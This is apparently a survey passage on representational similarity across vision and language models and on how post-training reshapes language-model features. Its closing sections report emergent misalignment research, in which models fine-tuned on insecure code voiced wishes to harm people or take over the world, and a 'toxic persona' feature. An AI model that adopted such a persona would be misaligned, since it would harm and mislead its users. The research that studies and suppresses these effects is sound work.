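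Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They prove that a measure that ignores every invertible linear change can't distinguish representations with at least as many neurons as test examples, provided the examples' vectors are linearly independent. They also argue that stretching matters during training, because gradient descent learns from large directions first, as it did with the snow in the two-weight model.

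Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, measures how dissimilar a system's responses are for every pair of inputs, then correlates these dissimilarities with another system's. *Representational geometry*, an overview of the method, points out that this doesn't require matching individual neurons between the two systems. In the example, the animal-only network puts two photographs of the same animal at distance 0 and photographs of different animals at distance 2. The network with both properties puts photographs at distance 2 if they differ in one property and 2.83 if they differ in both. Over the six pairs, the two networks' distances correlate at 0.5, although their CKA was 0.71, so RSA and CKA scores are not interchangeable.

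### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained with different objectives on different data are converging toward the same statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things, much as networks see only photographs or sentences about the world. If capable networks all ended up with the same representation, the choice of objective would hardly matter.

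Huh and colleagues mainly argue that every task rules out some representations. Many representations would work for telling huskies from wolves, but far fewer would also work for judging distance, reading signs and predicting where a ball will land. Filling in random patches and predicting the next token each amount to many tasks at once, so few representations should suit either objective. They also argue that larger networks are better able to reach the best representation, and that a bias toward simple solutions, which they expect to grow with size, keeps large networks from finding needlessly different ones.

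The point about size applies only if the objectives have similar best representations. Sometimes more room would make the representations more alike. For example, the reconstruction network that kept brightness and discarded the dog's ears could store only one number, and with two it could have kept both. But training on recoloured crops doesn't reward a network for representing coat colour, however much room it has.

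Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Suppose that events in the world follow one another, and that a contrastive network learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations drawn at random. Under idealised conditions, the best representation satisfies

$$f(x_a)^\top f(x_b) = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur close together and $c$ is a constant. If two events occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their dot product is $\log 4$, or 1.39, plus the constant. This is true whether the network sees the events in pictures or reads about them, provided each observation identifies its event exactly. A caption that leaves out the dog's colour breaks this condition. The proof also keeps to one family of contrastive objectives and changes the kind of data, so it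 doesn't show that different objectives lead to the same place.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision networks and found that those that could solve more tasks had representations more similar to each other. It also compared vision networks with language models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia, and found that better language models had representations more similar to those of vision networks. The measure of similarity, called mutual nearest neighbours, takes the ten items that each network represents as most similar to a given item and calculates the fraction that the two lists share.

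The highest score in that comparison was about 0.16, so the two lists shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01 with the 1,024 pairs in the test, so the agreement is real, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong. Their results also suggest that training still matters. CLIP networks, which learn to match photographs with captions, agreed with language models more than other vision networks did, and fine-tuning the CLIP networks to name ImageNet categories reduced the agreement.

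### Scores that rise without any real agreement

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they represent. If two networks with $d$ neurons each produced unrelated random numbers for $n$ photographs, their linear CKA would be about $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.5 for 1,000 neurons and 1,000 photographs. Deeper networks also have more chances of a high score, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match.

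Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) correct for both effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They shuffle the items for one network so that the pairs no longer match, recompute the score many times, and count only the part of the real score that exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. Before the correction, linear CKA between vision and language models had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. After it, the correlation fell to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall geometry, and they present this as a weaker form of the hypothesis rather than a refutation.

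*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction itself could account for the loss of the trend in CKA, because when researchers take the best match over many layers, the threshold for a real score follows the largest of the random baselines. Agreement about neighbours is therefore better established than the lack of agreement about everything else.

### Does similarity carry over to other images?

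Two networks might represent photographs of flowers similarly but satellite images differently. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested this with 64 vision networks and 23 datasets. Thirty of the networks had learned from category labels, 14 by matching images with text, and 20 by self-supervision, which uses losses that need no labels or captions, such as matching views of an image or filling in missing patches.

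On each dataset, they computed the CKA of every pair of networks, which gives 2,016 scores. They then correlated the scores between each pair of datasets. The correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Two networks that are unusually similar on one set of images are therefore likely, though far from certain, to be unusually similar on another.

The correlation was highest for pairs of self-supervised networks and lowest when one network had learned from captions and the other from labels. Convolutional networks and transformers hardly differed. Networks of similar size were more consistent with each other than networks of very different size, but Ciernik and colleagues found size less important than the objective.

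A more controlled test used six networks, a convolutional one and a transformer for each of the three kinds of training, and compared each with the larger groups. For all six, similarities to self-supervised networks were the most consistent, so differences in architecture don't explain the pattern. Results from a variant of CKA that emphasises close neighbours also suggested that the objective is a main influence, although by that measure label-trained pairs were more consistent than caption-trained ones.

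These correlations measure whether the ranking of pairs carries over between datasets, not how similar the networks are. Suppose three pairs score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on one dataset and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on another. The correlation is 1, even though the networks are much more alike on the second dataset. If all 64 networks had converged completely, every score would be close to 1, and the correlation between the tiny remaining differences could take any value. So the study doesn't refute convergence, and a designer can't use it to predict how far a new objective would move a representation.

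The high consistency of self-supervised networks may also come from the variety of their training tasks, which Ciernik and colleagues mention as one possible reason for their result. The group includes networks trained to solve jigsaw puzzles, networks trained to predict how far a picture has been rotated, and DINOv2. A group with a wide range of similarities tends to produce higher correlations than one whose members are all alike, as the caption-trained networks were.

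Ciernik and colleagues also compared the similarity of networks' representations with the networks' accuracy, which bears more directly on convergence. On datasets limited to one kind of thing, such as flowers or pets, networks with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations, and no pair was both very accurate and very different in its representations. They found many such pairs on ImageNet. They suggest that varied photographs with rich backgrounds can be classified accurately in more than one way. A designer therefore can't assume that two accurate networks have similar representations, because one may rely on the background and the other on the object.

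The choice of test images can also hide disagreement between networks. *Dogs aren’t Cars*, a winning entry in the Re-Align Challenge at ICLR 2026, argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images. Suppose two networks each represent an image with two numbers. The first is 3 for a dog and $-3$ for a car, and the second is 1 or $-1$ depending on some detail that varies within each category. If the two networks encode unrelated details, their CKA is 0.99 on an equal mix of dogs and cars but 0 on dogs alone.

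When the entry's test images spanned many categories, the networks with the lowest capacity agreed most, contrary to the expectation that larger networks converge more. The proposed explanation is that a small network can represent only the categories that every competent classifier needs. When the test images showed only dog breeds, differences between architectures appeared. This is hard to reconcile with the close agreement Ciernik and colleagues found among accurate networks on pets, but their dataset includes cats as well as dogs, so some of that agreement may come from separating the two species.

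### Which networks resemble people?

A network may agree with other networks and still lack the intended concept, because they could all rely on the same proxy. Comparing networks with people is closer to what a designer needs.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, used a test in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. The choice is easy with a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree when the pictures show a knife, a table and a candelabra. Because of such disagreements, even a perfect predictor could match only about 67 percent of the answers, while guessing would match 33 percent. For a network, the researchers found the two pictures whose representations had the highest cosine similarity and counted the third as its choice.

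Neither a network's size nor its accuracy at naming ImageNet objects helped much in predicting how well its choices matched people's. The correlation with accuracy was just 0.099. Changing only the version of the classification loss altered the match substantially, while changing only the architecture made little difference. Two contrastive self-supervised networks, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, matched people better than three self-supervised networks that also compared views of a picture but used no negatives, even though those three were better at naming objects.

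Data mattered too. Networks trained on captioned images, or on labelled collections larger and more varied than ImageNet, matched human judgments better than networks trained on ImageNet, at least after Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted the representations. They fitted a linear transformation to some of the human judgments and tested it on pictures of other objects. The transformation raised the scores and reduced the differences between loss functions, so some of the objective's effect was probably on how strongly the representation weighted each property, rather than on which properties it contained. A designer may be able to correct a difference in weighting without retraining the network.

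Even after the adjustment, the best networks reached only 60 to 61.5 percent, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion captioned images. A model built directly from people's choices reached 64 percent. The ranking also varied by concept. Caption-trained networks were far ahead on sports equipment, but before the adjustment they were among the worst on vehicles.

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) tested whether networks generalise as people do. In one task, 91 people delivered pictured objects to one of two cartoon dinosaurs and had to work out from feedback what each dinosaur liked. For example, one might want metal things and the other might not. In a second task, 82 people chose between two pictures for a reward. No picture appeared twice. The researchers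 fitted a linear model to each network's representations, using feedback from earlier trials, and measured how well the model's estimates predicted people's next choices.

Across 86 networks, those trained on more images predicted people's behavior better (a rank correlation of 0.52), and so did larger ones (0.48). The correlation with size contradicts what Muttenthaler and colleagues found, possibly because the tasks differed, since learning a new rule could benefit from properties that hardly affect overall similarity. CLIP networks took the top seven places in the first task and the top six in the second, but they had also trained on the largest collections, of 400 million to 2 billion images. Correlations across all the networks therefore can't show whether the data, the size or the objective made the difference.

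### What goes with human-like answers in language models

Most language models share the same pretraining objective, so we can learn more about other choices than about the objective by comparing public models. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared 77 open models in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two things, such as a lion and a banjo, was more similar to a third. They used each model's answers to build a 30-dimensional map of 128 objects, then measured how much of the variation in a similar map of human judgments it explained.

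Individually, several choices correlated with a better match, including more parameters (a correlation of 0.45) and more training text (0.33). Neither explained anything further when Studdiford and colleagues put all the choices into one statistical model. The strongest predictor in that model was instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests and suitable answers, with a coefficient of 0.13. The coefficient for the width of certain layers was just under 0.05. Pretraining on images as well as text predicted a slightly worse match, but few of the models were trained this way. The advantage of instruction tuning also appeared when the test was repeated with 213 words for emotions.

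This doesn't establish that instruction tuning changes a model's concepts. The researchers built the maps from answers to questions so that people and models would take a comparable test, and because nobody knows which layer to compare across so many architectures. Each question ended with an instruction to reply with only the item's name, and a model without instruction tuning may represent lions and banjos well but be bad at following that instruction. But static word vectors, which come from a much smaller model and don't answer questions, matched people notably well. And GPT-5.4, which is far better than the open models at many tasks, matched people less well than some of them did.

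For a few model families, Studdiford and colleagues compared versions saved between training stages. The models matched people better after supervised fine-tuning and after direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks had less effect. These comparisons follow the same model through training, so they avoid many of the differences between families, but each stage brings new data along with any new objective.

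### Why public models can't settle the question

People who release a new kind of model usually change several things at once. In the collection that Ciernik and colleagues studied, every network trained on the largest datasets had learned from captions. Every network trained on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, had learned from labels, and no caption-trained network had used ImageNet or ImageNet-21k. No statistical method can separate the effect of an objective from the effect of a dataset if the two always occur together.

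Ciernik and colleagues tested the effect of data separately. They compared two versions of each of four convolutional architectures, one trained to classify objects in ImageNet and the other to classify scenes in Places365. Similarities among the scene networks were more consistent across datasets than those among the object networks, so training data affects this measure even when the objective stays the same. Their main analysis may have made data look unimportant because it included only networks trained on large, varied collections.

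Results from Demircan and colleagues show that correlations across public models can favor the wrong training loss. Among their 86 networks, those that separated object classes more sharply tended to predict people's behavior better, as did those whose representations were closer to the features that defined the tasks. The researchers then compared networks trained on the same 15 million captioned images with either CLIP's loss or SimCLR's, which matches altered copies of one picture. The SimCLR networks scored higher on both properties, but CLIP networks of the same size always predicted people's behavior better.

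### Comparisons that change only the objective

A controlled comparison would use the same training examples, architecture and size, and change only the objective. It would also repeat each run from several random starts, because a difference between two objectives means little unless we know how much two runs with the same objective differ. It would examine the same layer in each network and use the same test images, including a set from a single category.

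Comparisons of objectives also have to match training length. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed one CLIP network through training. The match between its representations and people's ratings of image quality peaked early and then declined, while its reliance on texture fell and its accuracy kept rising. Someone comparing an early version of this network with a late version of another could mistake a difference in training time for an effect of the objective.

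The comparison between CLIP's loss and SimCLR's meets most of these conditions. Networks trained with both losses together predicted people's behavior best, which suggests that the two losses lead a network to represent partly different things. But only CLIP's loss uses the captions. Demircan and colleagues point out that a caption may carry more information than a second copy of the same picture, so the networks had different information even though they had the same photographs. This difference would be hard to avoid, since the purpose of CLIP's objective is to use the information in captions.

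Luthra and colleagues controlled their contrastive learning experiment more tightly, using the same starting weights, batches and augmentations for each loss. They compared a contrastive loss without labels to two versions that added labels. The milder version produced nearly the same geometry as the label-free loss, while the stronger one produced an almost unrelated geometry. Yet a linear probe was only about four percentage points more accurate at identifying objects with the stronger version than without labels. A large change in geometry may therefore make little difference to whether a particular concept can be read from the network.

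*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result for seven models that learned about the same synthetic world of cities, each through a different geometric task, such as giving the distance between cities or the angle they form. In six of them, a probe could eventually read the cities' coordinates almost perfectly, so different objectives led to the same readable concept. The seventh, whose task concerned crossings, failed to learn its task. In the models examined most closely, the learned layout of the cities was essentially fixed after about 15 percent of training, although accuracy kept improving.

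All the tasks that worked in that world depended on where the cities were, which is probably why the objectives were interchangeable. By contrast, the networks in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* hardly represented a cue that mattered only for a reward outside their objective. Before changing an objective, a designer can check whether a network must represent the intended concept to do well on the current one. If so, better data or a better choice of layer may be enough. If not, the same loss would not push even a larger network to represent the concept.

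## How fine-tuning and RLHF change a language model's features

Suppose a developer trains a pretrained language model to refuse requests for help making poison. The model could form a new feature for dangerous requests, or it could keep the features for poison and harm that it formed while predicting text and learn to refuse when both are active. Its answers might be the same either way, but the difference matters to the developer because old features carry whatever associations they had in people's writing, and tools built on the pretrained model may miss a new feature.

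To find out which happened, researchers compare a model's features before and after post-training.

### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

Fitting a separate SAE to each model gives two dictionaries but doesn't show which entries match. A crosscoder is an SAE that fits one dictionary to both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

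Both models read the same text $x$. Let $h^{\text{base}}$ be the pretrained model's representation at some layer, and $h^{\text{chat}}$ the representation at the same layer after post-training. The crosscoder uses both to compute a single activation $f_j(x)$ for each feature $j$, which is zero for most features on most texts. Each feature has two directions, one per model, and the crosscoder rebuilds the representations (leaving out constant terms) as

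$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Training lowers the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps few features active:

$$L = \lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert\right)$$

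If a feature is useless for rebuilding the base model's representation, the penalty shrinks $d_j^{\text{base}}$ to nothing. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$r_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 marks a feature as shared, a value near 1 as specific to the chat model, and a value near 0 as specific to the base model.

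Lindsey and colleagues fitted a crosscoder with a million features to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each model and the rest shared. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in the two models, but a few thousand pointed in almost unrelated or even opposed directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way.

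Most of the model-specific features were hard to interpret. A later Anthropic paper, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, found that such features tend to be active on many inputs and respond to several unrelated things. This would be odd if each feature were a concept the model had learned from fine-tuning.

### How the penalty can invent a new feature

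*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the crosscoder's own training objective can make a concept that existed before fine-tuning look new in two ways.

One problem is shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1.5 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model. If the crosscoder reconstructs an amount $u$ of a concept whose true strength is $a$, its loss is $(a - u)^2$ for the error plus $\lambda u$ for the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest at $u = a - 0.5$, so the crosscoder reconstructs 1.0 in the chat model and nothing in the base model. The relative decoder norm is then 1, and the concept appears specific to the chat model, although the base model has it at a third of the strength.

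The other problem is that the loss is no lower for one shared feature than for two separate ones. A shared feature with an activation of 1 and a direction of length 2 in each model has a penalty of $2 + 2 = 4$. Splitting it into two features that are active on the same texts, one for each model, also gives a total penalty of 4. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions, in a crosscoder they trained.

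To detect both problems, they take the direction of a supposedly chat-only feature and calculate how much of it would best fit the base model's representations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x) \rVert^2$$

They do the same for the chat model and divide the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model. In the example above, the ratio would be a third. They can tell which of the two problems occurred by applying the same calculation separately to the part of the base representation that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses.

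A different sparsity rule prevents most of these errors. A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on length and keeps a fixed number of the strongest features active across each batch. Shrinking a useful direction therefore no longer reduces a penalty, and representing one concept with two features takes up two of the limited active slots. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the original crosscoder marked 3,176 features as chat-only, but most failed the checks. Most of the features that the BatchTopK crosscoder marked as chat-only passed.

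Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect behaviour. They added the features to the base model's representation, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's. Near the start of a reply, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked BatchTopK features closed 50 percent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 percent. With the original crosscoder, ranking features by relative decoder norm didn't identify the ones that most affected the predictions.

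Many of the features that passed are easy to interpret. One responds to false information from the user, and several respond to different reasons for refusing. Another had an activation of 57 when the user asked the model when it had been scared, but only 16 when the user asked when people are scared. About 40 percent were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

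Even these features may not be new concepts, because the crosscoder computes one activation per feature, shared by both models. Suppose the base model has a direction for danger that is active in crime stories, and post-training makes the same direction active on requests for bomb recipes. To rebuild the representations of those requests, the crosscoder needs a feature that contributes only to the chat model, so an old concept with a new use gets the same label as a new concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell the two apart. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead start with an SAE fitted to the original model and fine-tune its dictionary to see how each feature changes.

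### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The post-training method may affect how many model-specific features appear. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of two open models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to reproduce a larger model's full solutions, which were filtered for correct final answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. This reward did not use human preferences, so the results may not carry over to RLHF.

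They then tested the models on mathematics and on multiple-choice questions about other subjects. The scores are percentages:

| Test | 4B base | 4B SFT | 4B RL | 7B base | 7B SFT | 7B RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
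| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
| SciQ (science) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

Reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning on every test. The largest differences outside mathematics arose partly because supervised fine-tuning made the models worse. It lowered the 7B model's score on CommonsenseQA, for example, from 77.6 to 30.1 percent. The 4B model improved greatly on that test under reinforcement learning, but it had started at the level of guessing among the five answers, so it may have learned to choose an answer in the required form rather than gained common sense.

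Crosscoders showed a similar contrast. Most features had a relative decoder norm near 0.5 after either kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning also produced many features with norms above 0.8, some close to 1, and a number with norms close to 0. The base model had the features near 0, but the fine-tuned model seemed to have lost them. Reinforcement learning produced few features at either extreme. The same pattern appeared in a crosscoder fitted to the base model and both trained models together, and in an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

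These crosscoders used the original kind of penalty, so some of the apparently new features may be old ones that grew stronger. Even then, the difference would suggest that supervised fine-tuning changed the models more than RL did. But the objective may not be the cause, because the supervised models learned from another model's writing, while the RL models learned from their own, and supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate 50 times as high. Researchers could separate these effects by fine-tuning the base model on its own correct solutions and matching the size of the updates.

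Shi and colleagues also report that supervised fine-tuning settled early on a stable set of features, while the 50 most distinctive features under reinforcement learning kept changing. However, they fitted a new crosscoder at each stage of training, and they warn that features from separately trained crosscoders are not directly comparable. If reinforcement learning hardly changed the model, the ranking of the most distinctive features could also be mostly noise.

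They then looked for features that might explain the better results outside mathematics. For each of the five multiple-choice tests, they took the questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model didn't, and found the features most strongly boosted in the RL model at the last token. Fifty features met their threshold on all five tests in the 4B model, and 16 in the 7B model.

Setting these features to zero in the RL models made 14 to 46 percent of those correct answers wrong, depending on the model and the test. Setting them to a fixed high value in the base models corrected 12.5 to 56 percent of the wrong ones. Shi and colleagues found similar effects on two tests they hadn't used to choose the features, and concluded that the features control generalisation across tasks.

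That conclusion needs a comparison with randomly chosen features, which the paper doesn't report. On the selected questions, the RL model always starts out right and the base model always starts out wrong, so an intervention can only lower the RL model's accuracy and raise the base model's. OpenBookQA offers four answers. If an intervention made the base model switch at random from its wrong answer to one of the other three, it would correct about a third of the questions, which is close to the 36 percent gain reported for the 4B model. One of the two additional tests, PIQA, offers only two answers, so any switch from a wrong answer gives the right one. The results show that these features can change answers, but they are much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning strengthened a general ability.

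### Six objectives for learning preferences

Developers can choose from several objectives for training on preferences. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares six of them on SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, using versions of UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated by an AI model.

They measured how easily a linear probe could read the preference between two answers. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's representation from the preferred one's, or the reverse, and trained the probe to tell which order they had used. The table shows the probe's accuracy in percent at each model's best layer.

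| Method | What the objective does | SmolLM3 | Llama | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The starting model | 76.6 | 84.4 | 89.0 |
| PPO | Raises a reward in small steps, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model | 76.6 | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| GRPO | Rewards an answer for beating the average of several answers to the same request | 81.8 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| DPO | Makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model | 76.7 | 80.3 | 84.7 |
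| SimPO | Compares the two answers by average log probability per token, without a frozen copy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 89.1 |
| ORPO | Imitates the preferred answer and penalises high odds of the rejected one | 76.9 | 78.6 | 85.4 |
| KTO | Learns from single answers labelled good or bad, without pairs | 92.2 | 95.8 | 97.0 |

KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to read in all three models. DPO and ORPO made them harder to read in Llama and Qwen3, and PPO and SimPO changed almost nothing. Sinha and colleagues conclude from crosscoders that DPO rotated many of the features the two models share, while ORPO weakened them.

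These differences may not come from the objectives, because the probes appear to have used each method's own version of the data. KTO's version has separately labelled answers instead of pairs, which could make the probe's task easier whatever the model has learned. GRPO's gain is harder to explain this way, because PPO used the same version as GRPO and its probe accuracy stayed at the starting level. If the objectives do cause the differences, KTO would be the best choice for a developer who wants to monitor preferences with a probe.

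Sinha and colleagues attribute KTO's result to its weighting bad answers more heavily than good ones, but the settings they list give both the same weight.

In Llama, ORPO's result probably reflects general damage to the model. On MT-Bench, a test in which another language model scores conversations out of ten, the starting model scored 6.33 and the ORPO version 2.12. ORPO also lowered Qwen3's score, from 7.35 to 5.41. ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's, so a lower rate might have avoided the collapse. With the other methods, the probe's accuracy at reading preferences wasn't linked to the quality of the model's answers. SimPO gave Llama its best MT-Bench score, 6.62, without changing the probe's accuracy, while KTO's score was 6.31, about the same as the starting model's.

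The study also can't show how preference training affects a purely pretrained model, because all three models had already been through instruction tuning. Sinha and colleagues trained them with LoRA, which limits how much a model can change by adding only a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. Each correction had rank 16, so it could shift that matrix's output, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, along at most 16 directions. Full fine-tuning might have changed the models more.

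Sinha and colleagues report training SAEs with 4,096 features on only 200,000 tokens, but the feature they follow in Llama is number 15,132, so the description can't be entirely right. About 95 percent of the crosscoder features never became active. The probe results are therefore more useful than the claims about rotation and weakening, but even the probe results need to be repeated with the same test pairs for every method.

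### The persona selection model

If post-training mostly reuses old features, the concepts it draws on should come from the people and characters in the pretraining text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic develop this idea, proposing that post-training selects and refines one of the personas the model learned in pretraining, the Assistant. If they are right, we should be able to predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give the answer it contains.

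A strict version of the idea treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. Suppose that a model gives a 98 percent probability to the Assistant being a conscientious programmer and 2 percent to its being a saboteur. The first inserts a security hole without being asked in 1 percent of answers, and the second in 50 percent. One training example with such a hole raises the saboteur's probability to

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.5}{0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.01} \approx 0.51$$

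and a second raises it to 0.98. The loss covers only the code, but the model now expects the Assistant to do other things that saboteurs do.

This could explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. In the original experiments, models trained to write insecure code also generated text expressing a desire to harm people or take over the world.

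However, the same reasoning could explain the opposite result. If a careless but well-meaning programmer were five times as common as the saboteur and just as likely to write insecure code, more examples would not change that five-to-one ratio, and the saboteur's probability would never rise above one in six. The theory's prediction therefore depends on whether the training examples look more like sabotage than carelessness, which is hard to judge without knowing the result. This is less of a problem in another case that Marks and colleagues describe, in which a model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds began to say that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

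The model's features provide more direct evidence. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE fitted to the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Feature 10 steered the original model toward misaligned behaviour more strongly than any other feature. In pretraining text, this "toxic persona" feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In real conversations, it was active on attempts to get round the model's restrictions, especially attempts to give the assistant a different character.

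One feature is more active in the misaligned versions of GPT-4o, and steering with it can strengthen or suppress the misalignment. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning directed the model toward an existing kind of character rather than creating misalignment from scratch.

There is strong evidence that the feature existed before fine-tuning and affects behaviour, but this doesn't rule out that fine-tuning also created new features. The SAE learned its dictionary from the base model, so any new direction would mostly have ended up in the SAE's reconstruction error.

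Marks and colleagues point out that SAEs fitted to pretrained models usually work well on post-trained ones, and that features for sarcasm or secrecy in human writing produce the same traits in the Assistant when researchers add them to its representations. But they note that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that form later. If so, researchers would find mostly old features even when many new ones existed.

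### The Assistant Axis

The Assistant also seems to build on characters the model learned earlier. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked three open models to answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost. They discarded answers in which a model didn't take on its role and averaged the representations of the rest. They then averaged the representations of the model's answers as its usual self and subtracted the mean over all the roles. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

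The Assistant direction closely matches the main direction along which the roles differ. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie toward the Assistant's end, and roles such as ghost and bard lie toward the other. Adding the direction to a model's representations made it less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt asked it to play a harmful character. Subtracting it made the model more willing to claim to be someone else. For example, when Qwen 3 32B was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, but after the direction was subtracted it said it was born in São Paulo.

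Lu and colleagues took the axis from two post-trained models and added it to the corresponding base models to find out how much of this existed before post-training. The base models then completed "My job is to" with more descriptions of therapists and consultants and fewer of religious callings. This suggests that the Assistant inherits a direction for helpful, professional people from the base model, and that post-training connects it with being an AI.

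In a separate test, the main directions of variation among roles were nearly identical in the post-trained Gemma 2 27B and its base model. The base model was reading answers that the post-trained model had written, so the result shows that the base model represents the differences between those answers, although it might not produce those differences in its own answers.

After post-training, the models can still drift away from the Assistant's end. They stayed close to it in conversations about coding, but moved away when simulated users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Drift doesn't always cause harm, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant. Still, the further a model's first reply was from the Assistant's end, the more often it answered a harmful question in its next reply, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

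Lu and colleagues reduced the harm by setting a minimum $\tau$ for the representation's component along the axis $v$, taken here to have length 1:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(v^\top h - \tau,\, 0)$$

If $\tau$ is 2 and the component is 0.5, the formula adds $1.5v$ to bring the component up to 2. If the component is already above 2, the formula adds nothing. Applying this at several layers reduced harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers used these same evaluations to choose the best of many settings, so the method may work slightly less well on other prompts and tests.

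Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the Assistant character. A preference objective can make one character the default without removing the features of other characters, and a suitable prompt or further training can activate those features. Tests of whether training has removed a harmful concept should therefore include attempts to reactivate it.

### Could heavier reinforcement learning build new concepts?

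Most of this evidence suggests that post-training reuses features learned in pretraining. In Claude 3 Sonnet, at most 0.5% of the features in the dictionary were specific to the fine-tuned model, and some of those may be artefacts. The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 also formed during pretraining, and post-training mainly changed how active they are.

A small share of the features can still account for much of a model's behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B, about 1,600 features closed half the gap between the base and chat models at the start of a reply. Those that are easy to interpret concern situations that are rare in ordinary text, such as a user asking an AI system about its feelings. We would expect a model to form features for these situations once they affect its loss or reward. Marks and colleagues leave open whether such features extend the Assistant or are learned from scratch.

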